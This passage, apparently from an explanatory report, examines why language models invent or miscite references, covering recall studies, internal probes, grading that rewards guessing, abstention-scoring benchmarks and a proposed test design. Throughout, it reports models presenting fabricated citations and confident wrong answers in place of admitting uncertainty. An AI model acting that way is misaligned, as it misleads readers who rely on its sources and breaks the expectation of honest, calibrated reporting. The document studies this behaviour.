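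The request can also lead a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins to list the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami", which has no true continuation. A more ordinary example is a request for ten papers on a topic that only six papers cover. A model may also accurately reproduce a false reference from its training data.

### Famous papers are easier to recall

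If memory is the main difficulty, models should do better with references that appear often in their training data. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, tested this with GPT-4.1, using a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often it appears. Without search, the model suggested five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Niimi looked up all 100 on Google Scholar and found that 15 references were completely correct, 68 had errors but referred to real papers, and 17 referred to papers that didn't exist.

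Niimi used software to score how similar each reference to a real paper was to the correct one, with 1 meaning a near-perfect match. The score correlated strongly (0.75) with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, and a tenfold increase in citations went with a rise of about 0.2 in similarity. Above about 1,000 citations, many references matched the correct ones nearly word for word. For the paper that introduced the vision transformer, for example, GPT-4.1 correctly listed all 12 authors.

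A simpler comparison in the same study is less convincing. Niimi split all 100 references at the median citation count and found that the highly cited half averaged 1.245 points out of 2 for accuracy, compared with 0.725 for the other half. But the 100 references included the 17 papers that don't exist. These have no citations, so they presumably went into the less-cited half and lowered its average.

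Niimi's *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), a longer analysis of the same references, puts the start of near-perfect recall at 1,248 citations. This was the lowest citation count in a cluster of near-perfect references, but GPT-4.1 still made errors when citing more famous papers. For example, it gave the wrong year, journal and page numbers for Lewis and colleagues' paper on retrieval, which had 12,218 citations. A student shouldn't assume that a reference is right because the paper is famous.

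Some errors appear to combine similar papers. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 attributed "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to Goodfellow's team, but that title doesn't match either paper. In this case, more exposure to the topic may have made the error more likely by giving the model more similar titles to confuse.

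Fabricated citations can also contain real parts. When Niimi asked about a method for analysing customers, GPT-4.1 invented a paper by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Those two surnames come from one real paper, the first half of the title comes from another, and the cited journal exists, so a search for any of these parts would find something real.

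Niimi also checked which parts of the 68 partly correct references were right. Titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals improved only at around 1,000 citations. This makes sense if people often mention a paper by its title or first author but rarely give the other details outside a reference list.

The year had almost no relationship with citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when a topic was popular, but the prompt may be a better explanation. It contained a request for "recent" papers and a sample entry dated 2023. In all four errors that Niimi presents in detail, GPT-4.1 changed an earlier year to 2023. Either the request or the sample may have led to these changes.

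Citation counts are only a proxy for exposure, since a highly cited paper is usually also older and more widely taught. But the pattern fits the higher fabrication rates that Linardon and colleagues found for less-studied disorders. Lack of exposure may also contribute to the drop from popular to recent papers that Rao and Callison-Burch found with search turned on.

### A test of 108,000 references

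Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collected far more references, although from smaller models. They asked nine open models from 2024 and 2025, without search, for papers on 50 computer science topics, requesting 5, 10 or 15 references at a time in eight citation styles. This produced about 12,000 references per model. The researchers checked them against the OpenAlex database, then used GPT-5.4-mini with web search to recheck the doubtful ones. Two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of 200 labels.

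Citation style made no significant difference, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in a reference's contents rather than its format. Authors were the least accurate field for every model. When the models had to give 15 references, they got the authors right in 3% to 13% of cases. This doesn't necessarily mean that each name is harder to remember than a year, because an author list can contain a dozen names.

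The table shows the results for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 when they gave 15 references at a time. The distilled versions had extra training on reasoning produced by DeepSeek-R1.

| Correct | 14B | 14B distilled | 32B | 32B distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 7.1% | 3.4% | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Title | 29.1% | 10.9% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Year | 27.4% | 21.5% | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Journal or conference | 23.0% | 12.5% | 38.6% | 29.2% |
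| DOI | 20.0% | 6.4% | 53.5% | 18.8% |
| Whole reference | 2.9% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The model with 32 billion parameters did better on every field than the one with 14 billion, which supports the idea that capacity matters. But size isn't the only factor. When the models gave only five references, a distilled model with 8 billion parameters got the authors right 20.4% of the time, the best result of all nine models.

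Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning-oriented distillation makes recall worse. It clearly did for the 14B model, but for the 32B model author accuracy barely changed, and with five references per request the distilled version did slightly better on authors and years. Most of the fall in complete references may come from DOI accuracy, which dropped from 53.5% to 18.8%. The results at least show that training a model to reason doesn't automatically improve its memory for references.

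The ordinary 32B model's high DOI score is strange, because the model got the DOI right more often than the title. The checking method may have contributed, since it began by looking up any DOI the model gave and might have accepted one that belonged to an unrelated paper. Linardon and colleagues found many such DOIs in GPT-4o's fabricated references.

Accuracy also depended on a reference's position in the list. The error rate was lower for the first two references, rose sharply at the third and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models list the references they have memorized most reliably first. Someone who wants one good starting point may therefore do better to ask for one or two papers than for fifteen.

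### Looking for errors inside a model

Chen and colleagues next looked for signs of these errors in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the non-distilled 32B model in the table. They fed finished references back into the model and recorded the numbers it computed at each of its 64 successive layers. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that use those numbers to predict whether part of a reference is wrong, and tested them on topics not used in training.

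The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen error as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct entry. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on, such as titles, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on other fields.

The model therefore doesn't seem to have a single internal signal for an invented reference. A signal that the authors are wrong is little help in detecting a wrong title. This is consistent with the many corrupted citations that combine a correct title with false authors. The signals for different fields were less separate in a second model, Mistral Small, so the separation may depend on the model.

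A successful probe also doesn't show that the model could detect a false reference before writing it, since the researchers measured the model's activity while it processed the finished text. The probe might have relied on something simpler than the model's memory of the paper. When tested on the years in references, the probe worked best at the second of the 64 layers, when the model had hardly begun to process the reference. The probe could have learned that some years are wrong more often than others.

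To test whether specific parts of the model cause errors, the researchers searched its roughly 1.77 million neurons, or small computing units, for those whose activity correlated with mistakes in each field of a reference. The number they selected ranged from 30 for DOIs to 224 for titles. They then had the model write new references with those neurons either switched off or made four times as active. For comparison, they switched off the same number of random neurons.

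Each row of the table shows the accuracy of a field when the researchers changed the neurons they had selected for it.

| Field | No change | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons ×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Journal or conference | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
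| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching off the selected neurons improved accuracy by about six percentage points for both titles and authors. It barely changed accuracy for DOIs and slightly lowered it for years and journals. Each condition had only about 100 references, so each improvement amounts to about six references. Switching off so few random neurons lowered title accuracy by a surprising 16 points, which suggests that the results are quite sensitive to small changes or chance.

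Making the selected neurons more active reduced accuracy in every field, which Chen and colleagues treat as their clearest evidence of cause and effect. But they didn't make random neurons four times as active for comparison, so some of the damage could come from disturbing the model in general. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. The experiment gives some reason to think that specific neurons contribute to false titles and authors, but it is far from a practical repair.

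### Why a model guesses instead of declining

Poor memory alone doesn't explain why a model gives a false reference instead of admitting it doesn't know the right one. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores best on average by always answering, even when its answer is unlikely to be right.

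Suppose a model can recall the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to answer the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it can expect to score 64 while giving 36 false answers. A leaderboard that reports only the number of correct answers would rank the model higher for guessing.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests graded answers in this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with some hallucination. The researchers think that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much if developers mainly compete on the others. They propose that the main tests subtract points for wrong answers, as some national exams do, and state the penalty in the instructions.

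The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it shows only which strategy gets the best score, not how much of a model's guessing comes from tests of this kind. Developers choose their own rewards for post-training, and a company could reward its model for abstaining even if the model then dropped a few places on a leaderboard. The argument puts much of the responsibility on those who design public tests, which is relevant because three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it.

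Some evidence suggests that post-training changes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after post-training. Kalai and Vempala present this loss of calibration as a tradeoff for reducing hallucination, because a calibrated model would have to hallucinate more. A better-calibrated model therefore does not always make fewer false statements.

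Chen and colleagues' results suggest that post-training has little effect on how well a model remembers references. They compared the base version of Qwen3-30B with a version trained to follow instructions. When asked for 15 references at a time, the base version got 2.3% completely right and the instruction-trained version got 3.1%. But both had to produce a fixed number of references, so the comparison doesn't show whether post-training made the model more willing to guess.

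An incentive to abstain would also help only if a model could detect when its answer was likely to be wrong. The probes suggest that at least some models contain information about this, although those models may not use it when they answer.

### Tests that count abstentions

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describe a test that penalises guessing. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and engineering, which models answer without search or other tools. Models are told to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

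In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get for declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 got more answers right. Some models that did well on general tests, including MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, did badly on this one because they guessed so often. General ability was therefore a poor guide to whether a model would decline a question it couldn't answer correctly.

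Models have improved considerably since then. In October 2026 the company introduced a harder version without the questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon the top score, 54. The table compares four models, with some percentages calculated from the published scores. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from an Artificial Analysis ranking from earlier in 2026.

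| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Harder | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Harder | 59% | 5% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 made fewer errors than GPT-5 because it answered many more questions correctly, not because it had become more cautious. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time, rather than abstaining or giving a partial answer, compared with 81% for GPT-5.

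Accuracy and guessing also vary separately among newer models. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the October results, but it gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model can therefore perform well without guessing at nearly everything it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test, but accuracy doesn't show how often either model guesses.

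A typical question is about the energy content of a ton of coal coke. None of the questions cover publication details or page numbers, so the test is only indirect evidence about references. The researchers also chose questions that leading models found difficult, so models should make fewer errors on everyday questions. Still, a model that lacks a reference must also either guess or abstain.

At least one prominent leaderboard now penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions. Artificial Analysis (2026) includes the test in its general index of AI models, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. In the earlier example, guessing at all 40 unknown answers would raise accuracy by four percentage points and add 0.4 points to the index. But every answer the model didn't get right would now count as a hallucination, so it would lose the full five points. This scoring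 is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommended, although it covers only one part of the index.

### When the user insists on citations

A user can also make guessing more likely by requiring a reference. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. They used software to check the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. References were more often invalid or inconsistent when the citation requirements were stricter.

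One would expect this if models run out of references they can recall but still have to satisfy the request. It also fits Chen and colleagues' test, where references became less accurate after the first two. An instruction to cite every claim may lead a model without a reliable source to invent one, even though the instruction sounds like a safeguard.

The experiment was small, averaging nine documents per system across several kinds of instructions. Automatic checks can also reject genuine references, and stricter instructions may produce more details for the checks to reject. So the result is better evidence that instructions matter than it is of how much they matter for any one system.

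Removing the citation requirements didn't solve the problem either. With unconstrained prompts, the systems made unsupported claims about concepts more often than they fabricated citations. An essay without references may therefore look safer just because the reader has no references to check.

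## Whether invented citations are evidence of poor comprehension

A reader who looks for Hartwell and Oduya's article and can't find it will probably start to doubt the explanation that came with it. Teachers react in a similar way to an essay with an invented source, because a student who had done the reading would have had real sources to cite. Applied to a language model, the reasoning goes like this:

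1. Anyone who understands a subject either knows its sources or knows that they don't know them.
2. The model invents sources on the subject.
3. Therefore, the model doesn't understand the subject.

The conclusion follows only if a model that invents a source has not learned a real one and has no way to detect that it hasn't. That assumption is doubtful, and so is the opening claim about people.

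### Knowing a subject and knowing its sources

Someone can understand the testing effect without remembering where they learned about it or knowing who ran the original experiments. A retired teacher might have used recall practice for thirty years and know when it tends to fail, yet be unable to name a paper on it. None of the abilities in the working definition of understanding, such as classifying new cases or noticing errors, requires knowing an author's name or a page number.

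In some subjects, though, the sources are part of the content. A lawyer who can't name the case behind a rule may not know which courts have to follow it, and a historian who can't say which letters support a claim can't judge how strong the claim is. An invented court case is therefore stronger evidence that a model misunderstands the law than an invented psychology paper is that it misunderstands the testing effect.

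The argument allows for the retired teacher, as long as she realises that she can't name a paper. It therefore depends mostly on the assumptions that people know the limits of their own memory and that invented references show a model lacks this knowledge.

Whether a model invents sources also depends on the topic and the request. GPT-4o, for example, fabricated a much larger share of its references on binge eating disorder than on depression. A model may guess because its training rewarded guessing, or because the user insisted on ten references. A student who guesses in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers often knows that it's a guess. Chen and colleagues' probes detected signs of false details in one model's internal activity, so a model that gives a false reference may still contain information about the error.

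### How people remember sources

Psychologists use the term source memory for remembering where, when or how one learned something. People generally find this harder than remembering what they learned, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*.

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) offers an influential explanation. In its framework, as *Monitoring what is real* describes it, memories are not labeled with their source, so people infer the source from other features. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

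People also use plausibility to work out where they read something. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This works well when the statement appeared where one would expect, but leads to mistakes when it didn't. The person can make the inference without any memory of reading the statement.

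The corrupted citation in the worked example looks a lot like this kind of mistake. Karpicke and Roediger are psychologists who had already published on the subject in *Psychological Science*, so that journal is a sensible guess for their 2008 paper, which appeared in *Science*. A psychologist who knew the research well could make the same error.

*The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* describes evidence that people acquire most beliefs without recording a source and often work one out afterwards. If so, people who understand a subject will sometimes name the wrong source in good faith, which contradicts the argument's opening claim.

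The comparison has limits. A person trying to remember a source usually wants to recall an experience, such as reading a newspaper, whereas a reference is a fact about the published record, which someone might know without having read the paper. The psychology also explains errors in human memory, and similar errors in a model could have quite different causes.

The comparison is weakest for fabricated citations. A person who misremembers a source will usually name a real newspaper or book, and is much less likely to invent two authors, a title, a volume and a page range for a nonexistent article. This does sometimes happen. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) quotes F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who warned that cited sources are "occasionally even imaginary". But most researchers look up page numbers because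 they know they can't remember them. The argument is about this kind of self-knowledge, and a model that invents a page range has failed to act on it.

### Quotation errors in medical papers

Published papers provide another comparison, because researchers presumably understand their own subjects fairly well. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature. A "quotation" here is any claim with a reference attached, even if it doesn't repeat the source's words.

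An estimated 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way, and an estimated 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. One paper reported "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, which is a minor error. In a more serious case, a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome cited sources that didn't mention the condition. The error rate hasn't improved since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s.

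Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a rate from 5% to 46%. Baethge and Jergas also had to estimate how many quotations 22 of the studies had checked. Those studies had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the other 24, so 16.9% may be too low. On the other hand, many studies count it as an error to cite a review for a finding that came from an earlier paper, even if the finding is correct.

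One in six medical quotations is wrong, but that doesn't mean the people who wrote them don't understand medicine. Baethge and Jergas think that many errors happen under time pressure, or when writers revise a sentence and forget to change the reference. They also mention simple misreading, which is a comprehension failure. You can't tell from the reference list alone which of these caused a particular error.

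These errors are the human equivalent of unsupported citations, not of fabricated ones. The rates also come from published papers, which authors and editors had a chance to correct, so comparing them directly with rates for a model's first draft would be biased against the model. But the errors do show that people can understand a subject and still be careless with its sources.

### How much an invented reference should count

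Even if the argument doesn't prove that a model has misunderstood a subject, an invented reference could still make this more likely. How much more likely depends on how often invented references accompany bad explanations and how often they accompany good ones:

odds of a bad explanation, given an invented reference = odds beforehand × (share of bad explanations with an invented reference ÷ share of good explanations with one)

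Suppose 10% of the students in a class misunderstood a topic, and 30% of them invent a source for their essays, compared with 1% of the students who understood it. A teacher who finds an invented source can reasonably suspect that the student misunderstood the topic, because the probability rises from 10% to 77%.

Suppose a model explains 10% of topics badly, and invents at least one reference in 50% of its bad explanations and 40% of its good ones. An invented reference then raises the probability that the explanation is bad from 10% to only about 12%. These numbers are made up, but they show why treating invented references as a sign of poor comprehension can mislead with models, even though it makes sense with students. Students who understand a topic have usually read something about it and know that inventing sources is dishonest, while many models invent references even for topics they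 can explain.

As models improve, an invented reference could become a much stronger sign of poor comprehension. This would happen if models almost never invented references on topics they could explain.

A topic's obscurity may also cause both failures. When a topic is little studied, a model probably has less to draw on, both for recalling references and for explaining the topic from memory. An invented reference can therefore be a useful sign that the model had little training data on the topic. It is less informative when the user has pasted in the chapter, because the model then relies on memory only for the references.

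Other results also suggest that models often lack the record of a paper, not an understanding of its subject. Rao and Callison-Burch got many more fully correct references just by giving models the database entry. Extra training on reasoning made one of Chen and colleagues' models worse at recalling references, so reasoning and recall don't always improve together.

### Right answers with the wrong evidence

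Scoring a model's answers and its evidence on the same questions is a more direct way to find out whether one failure occurs without the other. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents averaging about 41 pages. Models had to answer each question and draw a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supported their answer.

To build the answer key, AI agents gathered the evidence for each question, and the researchers then hid one piece at a time. If a strong model could no longer answer correctly without a piece, that piece counted as crucial. A response passed the joint test if its answer scored at least 4 out of 5 and its evidence either scored at least 4 out of 5 for relevance or included at least 60% of the crucial pieces.

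The table shows results for five of the 20 models. The answer score is an average out of 100, and the last column gives the percentage of responses that passed the joint test.

| Model | Answer score | Answer and evidence both right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

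Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but was far worse at pointing to the evidence, which suggests that wrong evidence is not a reliable sign of poor comprehension. The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't entirely even, because it received the original PDFs while the others received images of the pages, and another Gemini model helped gather the evidence for the answer key. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is more even, because it and Qwen3.6-Plus both received full-resolution images.

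Image quality also affected the two abilities differently. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels given to Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8, but the share of responses that passed the joint test fell by almost half, from 22.5% to 11.8%.

A model can answer correctly without understanding the document if it already knew the answer. Ma and colleagues removed questions that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without seeing the document, but a model with more general knowledge might still have known the answers to some of the rest. In those cases, a wrong citation could be a sign that the model hadn't used the page at all.

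Ma and colleagues conclude that models really are citing the wrong evidence, even though drawing boxes is an odd way to cite. Slightly misplaced boxes caused only 1% to 5% of failures, while citing the wrong page or element caused 35% to 52%. The rest were wrong answers.

Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested whether the format was the cause. They gave six open models 719 of the questions and had each model either draw boxes or quote its evidence word for word. A separate program then matched each quote to a place in the document.

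When the models drew boxes, 82% to 97% of their correct answers lacked adequate evidence. When they quoted instead, this fell to between 39% and 65%, while answer quality hardly changed for five of the six models. Quoting also helped the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, find the right page, not just the right spot on it. It found the right page for 63% of the crucial evidence when quoting, compared with 31% when drawing boxes.

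Another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, gave a usable box in only a third of its responses. It often described the location in words instead, using page numbers, section titles or table names. A person who did this would seem to know where the evidence was, but these answers counted as failures on the benchmark.

Part of the improvement came from the matching program. When Liu and colleagues gave it the question and the model's answer instead of the quotes, it found 3 to 12 percentage points more of the crucial evidence for three models and up to 4 points less for the other three. The remaining failures include missing citations as well as wrong ones. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest failure rate with quotes, 65%, and gave a usable citation in only about half its responses.

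So Ma and colleagues probably overestimated how often the weaker models were confused about their evidence, but many correct answers still came with poor evidence. The poor citations pointed to the wrong part of a real document the model had been given, so they don't show how often a sound explanation comes with an invented paper.

Finding evidence and answering well are partly connected. Answers tended to improve as evidence did, except among responses with the worst evidence. This could be because some questions are easier both to answer and to trace to a page. But when Ma and colleagues gave four Qwen models only the relevant pages, the models' answer scores rose by 2 to 5 points. When the task involved several documents and the models received only the relevant one, scores rose by 5 to 13 points. A citation to the wrong passage in a supplied text is therefore some reason to check the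 answer, and probably a better reason than an invented item in a list of further reading.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Conversely, models sometimes misreport real sources. This is clearest when the model is given the text, because there is no doubt about which source it used. Many of the summaries that turned narrow findings into broad ones would have been comprehension failures even with a perfect reference.

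AI systems that search the web can still cite sources that don't fully support their answers. SourceCheckup, an evaluation published in 2025, tested whether the sources cited in medical answers supported the statements in them. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, reports that in this evaluation, valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model used retrieval.

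Another audit, DeepTRACE, tested popular AI search tools with 303 queries. According to Earth.com's article *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*, the cited sources didn't support roughly a quarter to almost half of the claims in the tools' search modes. For one deep research system, the figure was 97.5%. A rate that high may reflect how the system attached its citations more than how well it understood what it read. An unsupported claim can also be true, so these figures don't show how many claims were wrong.

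Suppose an answer states that recall practice beats rereading on a test five minutes later, and cites Roediger and Karpicke's 2006 paper. The paper reports the opposite, but the citation could have gone wrong in several ways:

- **The model misread the paper.** It had the results in its input but reversed them or confused the immediate test with the delayed one. This is a comprehension failure.
- **The search returned the wrong text.** The model may have received only the title and a sentence about the benefits of testing, and filled in the rest. It might have explained the results correctly if it had received them.
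- **The model chose the source after writing the claim.** It wrote the sentence from memory, then looked for a paper on the same subject. The sentence is still wrong, but the model didn't get it from misreading this paper.

Some systems are designed to cite in this last way. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* describes three ways for a model to answer questions about a patient's hospital notes: it can cite sentences as it writes, write the answer and add the citations afterwards, or start with a fixed set of sentences and write only from those. The second is similar to what people do when they hold a belief and then work out where it must have come from.

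Even if the claim had been true, the same three things could have gone wrong with the citation. A model might correctly explain that recall practice helps after a week but cite a paper that tested students only on the same day. The reader would then be misled about the paper, though not about memory.

A model can also read an unreliable source correctly. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore breaks each answer into small claims and checks whether the cited page supports each one and whether that page is credible. An accurate summary of an unreliable page would pass the first check and fail the second.

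### The case for a common cause

So far, the evidence suggests treating explanation and citation as separate abilities. A critic could reply that the model produces both by the same process, which favours likely text and doesn't check whether it is true. On this view, the explanation is right because true sentences about the testing effect are common, and the reference is wrong because a plausible page range is easy to produce and usually false. The invented reference would then be rare evidence of how the model produces its correct explanations too.

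Hicks, Humphries and Slater make a well-known argument of this kind in their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit". They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt explains that a bullshitter tries to deceive people about what he is up to but, unlike a liar, need not misrepresent the facts or his own beliefs. Hicks and colleagues apply the term to ChatGPT because it produces text that looks factual without any concern for whether it is.

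Many comprehension failures also resemble invented citations, because the model adds a claim that the chapter doesn't support, much as it might add a paper that doesn't exist. In Deng and colleagues' test on novels, sentences that matched none of the listed facts were the least likely to be faithful. A model that makes up plausible references when its memory has gaps might also make up plausible claims about parts of a chapter it missed or misunderstood.

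*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, objects that Frankfurt was describing people, so his concept doesn't apply to a language model, which isn't an agent. This seems right about deception, since there is no clear sense in which a model tries to hide what it is up to. But the critic doesn't need deception, only the claim that nothing in the process checks for truth. The post raises nearly the same worry when it warns that AI can simulate expertise without logical grounding.

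A process can be reliable without any concern for truth. People trust a thermometer, for example, because its readings depend on the temperature. A model is likewise reliable only where its output depends on the facts, and this varies with the task. When a model explains a chapter it has been given, it can draw on the text, but it has no such basis for citing a page number it never learned. The same model can therefore give good explanations and bad references, and a high error rate for one is weak evidence about the error rate for the other.

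The two failures are also only partly alike. Most of GPT-4's errors in the statistics feedback were not inventions, and using the wrong table or explaining a concept badly has little in common with making up a paper.

The account is also too broad for the critic's purpose. If every output of a language model is bullshit, then so are its correct explanations and references, and so are the outputs of a model that has never invented a citation. Someone who thinks that understanding requires a concern for truth already has a reason to deny that models understand anything. For them, the Hartwell and Oduya reference only illustrates that conclusion, without adding evidence for it.

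Claims that AI systems are indifferent to truth also fit some models better than others. Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, rarely guessed wrongly on Artificial Analysis's October 2026 test. Its behaviour depended on how likely it was to be right, whether or not that counts as concern for the truth.

### What a fabricated citation does show

A fabricated citation shows that the model gave a specific answer when it should have abstained or expressed doubt. It is therefore good evidence about the model's reliability on other details that can't be worked out from a general rule, such as dates, sample sizes, quotations and researchers' names. If the explanation of the testing effect had included the number of students in an experiment or the university where it took place, a reader who had found an invented reference should have checked those details before the general account of how recall affects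 memory.

An invented reference is also evidence about a model's calibration, although a single one isn't enough to measure it. A complete reference, with a volume and page range, normally implies that someone has looked it up. If a fifth of a model's references are false and they all look equally certain, their implied confidence is too high. The model could have written "There is research on this in secondary schools, but I can't give you a reliable reference", which would have been better calibrated without requiring any more knowledge of the testing effect.

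A citation should let readers check a claim without trusting whoever made it, and a fabricated one makes this impossible. "When fluency outpaces provenance" separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. A list of real references answers only the first. A patient deciding whether to stop taking a drug needs answers to all three, and may lack the time, journal access or medical knowledge to find them.

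If one reference in an answer turns out to be false, it makes sense to distrust the others until someone has looked them up. But even if all the references were real, the explanation would be no more trustworthy if it had reversed the results for the immediate and delayed tests. A reader who has the chapter can check for that error without looking at the references.

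## How to test explanation and citation separately

In the worked example, the model explained a supplied passage but listed references from memory. Comparing the two halves of its answer therefore mixes the effect of the task with the effect of the material the model had to work from. A better test changes one of these at a time.

### Four conditions

A tester could choose 20 cited claims from a chapter that has a reference list. For each claim, the tester would make four separate requests with web search turned off. The tester would ask the model to explain the claim, once with the chapter provided and once without it, and would ask for a source in the same two ways.

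| | Chapter supplied | Chapter not supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the claim | Reading and using a text | Knowing the subject already |
| Name a source | Finding and copying a reference | Remembering a paper's details |

When the model is given the chapter, it can name a claim's source by finding the claim, following its citation to the reference list and copying the right entry. Without the chapter, it has to rely entirely on what it remembers from training.

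Suppose a model names a suitable source for 95% of the claims when given the chapter but only 40% without it, while its explanations are good either way. The model can cite sources it is shown but doesn't remember enough of them. If it scored only 50% with the chapter, memory couldn't be the whole problem, because the answers were in its input. It might be misreading the chapter or matching claims to the wrong references.

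Each request needs a new conversation, because otherwise the chapter or an earlier answer would still be in the model's input. The chapter must include its reference list, or the two citation conditions would test much the same thing. When the model works from memory, any real paper that supports the claim should count as correct, even if the chapter cites a different one.

The two explanation conditions, with and without the chapter, also need a shared measure. The tester can compare how well the model solves new problems in each condition, since it would be unfair to mark a model down for departing from a chapter it hasn't seen.

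Retrieval adds a third column to the table, where a wrong answer could mean either that the search missed the right text or that the model misused what it found. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CL-bench* that tests with search tools rarely separate these failures. A tester can separate them by running the retrieval condition twice, first letting the model search and then putting the correct page or database record directly into its input. If the model does well only the second time, the failure was in the search.

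### Scoring an explanation

Three scores cover most of what a reader needs from an explanation:

faithfulness = supported statements ÷ all statements in the explanation

coverage = key points included ÷ all key points in the chapter

application = new problems solved ÷ all new problems

If nine of an explanation's ten statements are supported, its faithfulness is 90%. If it includes six of the chapter's 12 key points, its coverage is 50%.

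The first two formulas closely follow *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024), a method for scoring summaries with a language model, except that *FineSurE* counts sentences instead of statements. In the paper's example, only one of a summary's three sentences is free of factual errors, but the summary includes three of the four key facts, so it scores 33% for faithfulness and 75% for coverage. A summary can therefore include most of the key facts and still have factual errors in most of its sentences.

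Counting individual statements takes more work, but it lets the tester give partial credit for a sentence. The earlier sentence claiming that rereading helps because it makes students more confident would score two out of three if the tester counts the causal link as a separate statement.

People who know the subject should write the list of key points before they see any explanations, because a fluent explanation may influence their view of what mattered in the chapter. The model doesn't have to use the list's wording, since *UniSumEval* (2024) counts a key fact as covered if a reader can infer it from the summary.

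Song and colleagues also score conciseness, the share of sentences that relate to a key fact. This measure suits summaries but is less useful for explanations, because it would penalise a teacher's helpful example.

Neither faithfulness nor coverage measures how serious an error is. An explanation with 20 statements would score 95% whether its one mistake was misstating the number of students in an experiment or reversing the main result. The tester should report the kinds of error alongside the percentage, and could use the five kinds in the earlier table.

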